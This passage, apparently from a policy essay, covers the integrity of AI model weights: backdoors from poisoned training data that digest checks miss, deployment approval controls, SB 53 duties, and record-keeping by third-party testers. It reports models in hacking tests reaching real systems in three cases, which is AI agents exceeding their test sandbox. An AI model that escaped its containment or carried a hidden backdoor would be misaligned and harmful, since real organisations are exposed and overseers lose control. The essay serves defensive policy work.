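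RAND also lists poisoned training data among the threats that regular verification mitigates. This is too optimistic if verification means comparing digests, which can't reveal a backdoor learned in training.

RAND has published a framework for preventing the theft of weights, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that nobody has produced an equivalent for integrity. They want developers to adopt strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes, and to record what data they use and where it came from. They doubt that market incentives will produce enough of this work, so they recommend that NIST write voluntary security frameworks and that government teams try to break into developers' systems.

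A good framework would also cover the model that customers are using. The developer could store a reference digest for every approved version, and its servers could reject weights that don't match one. An insider might then try to get an altered version approved, which is a reason to require at least two people to authorise each deployment. If an intruder has a 1% chance of controlling each approver's account, and the chances are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.01%. But if the same administrator can reset both passwords, an intruder who controls the administrator's account could give both approvals. A tamper-resistant log would show who had approved each version.

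Voluntary guidance could gain some legal force through SB 53, which requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. If NIST recommended a recheck after unmonitored access, each developer would have to explain its approach to that standard and keep any promise it made.

Developers also deliberately give outsiders access to models for testing. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists model manipulation and access that persists too long among the risks, and divides the safeguards between developers and evaluators. One of the security principles it draws on is "assume breach", which security engineers use to mean designing a system as if an intruder were already inside, so that one stolen account can't reach everything. The principle guides system design and doesn't cover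 whether to keep using the weights after an intrusion.

### Asking a tester about old runs

A company that tests AI models may discover months after a test that it set the test up incorrectly, for example by leaving open an internet connection that it thought was closed. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that clients then have a contractual right to ask whether their own earlier test runs used the faulty setup.

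The tester could answer only if it had kept suitable records. The commentary recommends a dated record of every run, including the version of the test software, the network rules actually in force, the permitted targets, the model and its safeguards, and whether the client shared the system with others. It notes that a contractual statement that a test environment "is isolated" cannot replace these records, because they become important when that statement turns out to be false.

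The commentary also recommends that testers notify clients of any material fault in a system their runs used, even if the fault was found during someone else's test. Most incident clauses cover only direct effects on the client, such as exposure of its data. The broader duty to notify matters when several clients use the same test. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for hacking ability, found that public disclosures from its customers traced back to a single problem in one test scenario.

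Old records can reveal incidents that the victims missed. In the summer of 2026, according to SC Media, Anthropic went back through its records of more than 141,000 hacking tests and discovered that its models had reached real systems in three cases. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic was able to contact had not noticed.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If Anthropic had kept the records of only a random tenth of its runs, it would have had about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three cases and a 0.1% chance of finding them all. A small sample is enough to estimate how often a common fault occurs, but finding rare incidents requires nearly complete records. Even a full review may miss some cases, so three is a minimum.

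The same kind of record could help the keeper of a sealed test. If somebody discovered that an answer key had been reachable from the internet for two weeks, the keeper could identify the runs from those weeks, read their transcripts and repeat them. If a tester has done 10,000 runs at $50 each and 400 of them used the faulty configuration, repeating those 400 costs $20,000. If nobody knows which runs were affected, repeating all 10,000 costs $500,000.

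The proposed right only gets the client an answer, so a client that also wants the tester to repeat affected runs should put this in the contract. The contract could also count any run the tester can't trace as affected. This would create a presumption of compromise for test results and make the tester bear the cost of gaps in its own records. Testers might charge more for accepting this risk, but only they can reduce it by keeping better logs.

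### Who bears the doubt when the rules are silent

Without a presumption, a suspect model stays in service until someone with the power to withdraw it, usually its developer, decides to do so. A customer who suspects a backdoor has to persuade the developer or stop using the model. Private parties cannot sue under New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster, or under Illinois's, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). State attorneys general can seek penalties but would have to show that the developer broke a duty. If nobody was injured, the developer probably had no duty to report the access to the weights.

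In practice, outsiders have to prove tampering, while the developer holds the access logs and any trusted copies. Similarly, a published score on a sealed test stands unless the test's keeper withdraws it or a critic produces evidence of a leak.

Developers take some legal risk if they claim more than they know. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would have trouble relying on that exception if it announced that a dangerous model's weights were intact without having checked them against any reference. Saying "We found no evidence of tampering" would be much safer for the company, even after a poor search, so the rule may encourage cautious wording more than better checks.

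A large customer could obtain the digest of the model version it is buying and use its contract to require the developer to prove, within a few days of any unmonitored access, that the weights in service still match. If the developer couldn't prove this, the customer could suspend payment or leave. A developer with good records could provide this proof in an afternoon. A small company that buys access through a website lacks this bargaining power and would depend on regulators or larger customers to insist on the same terms.
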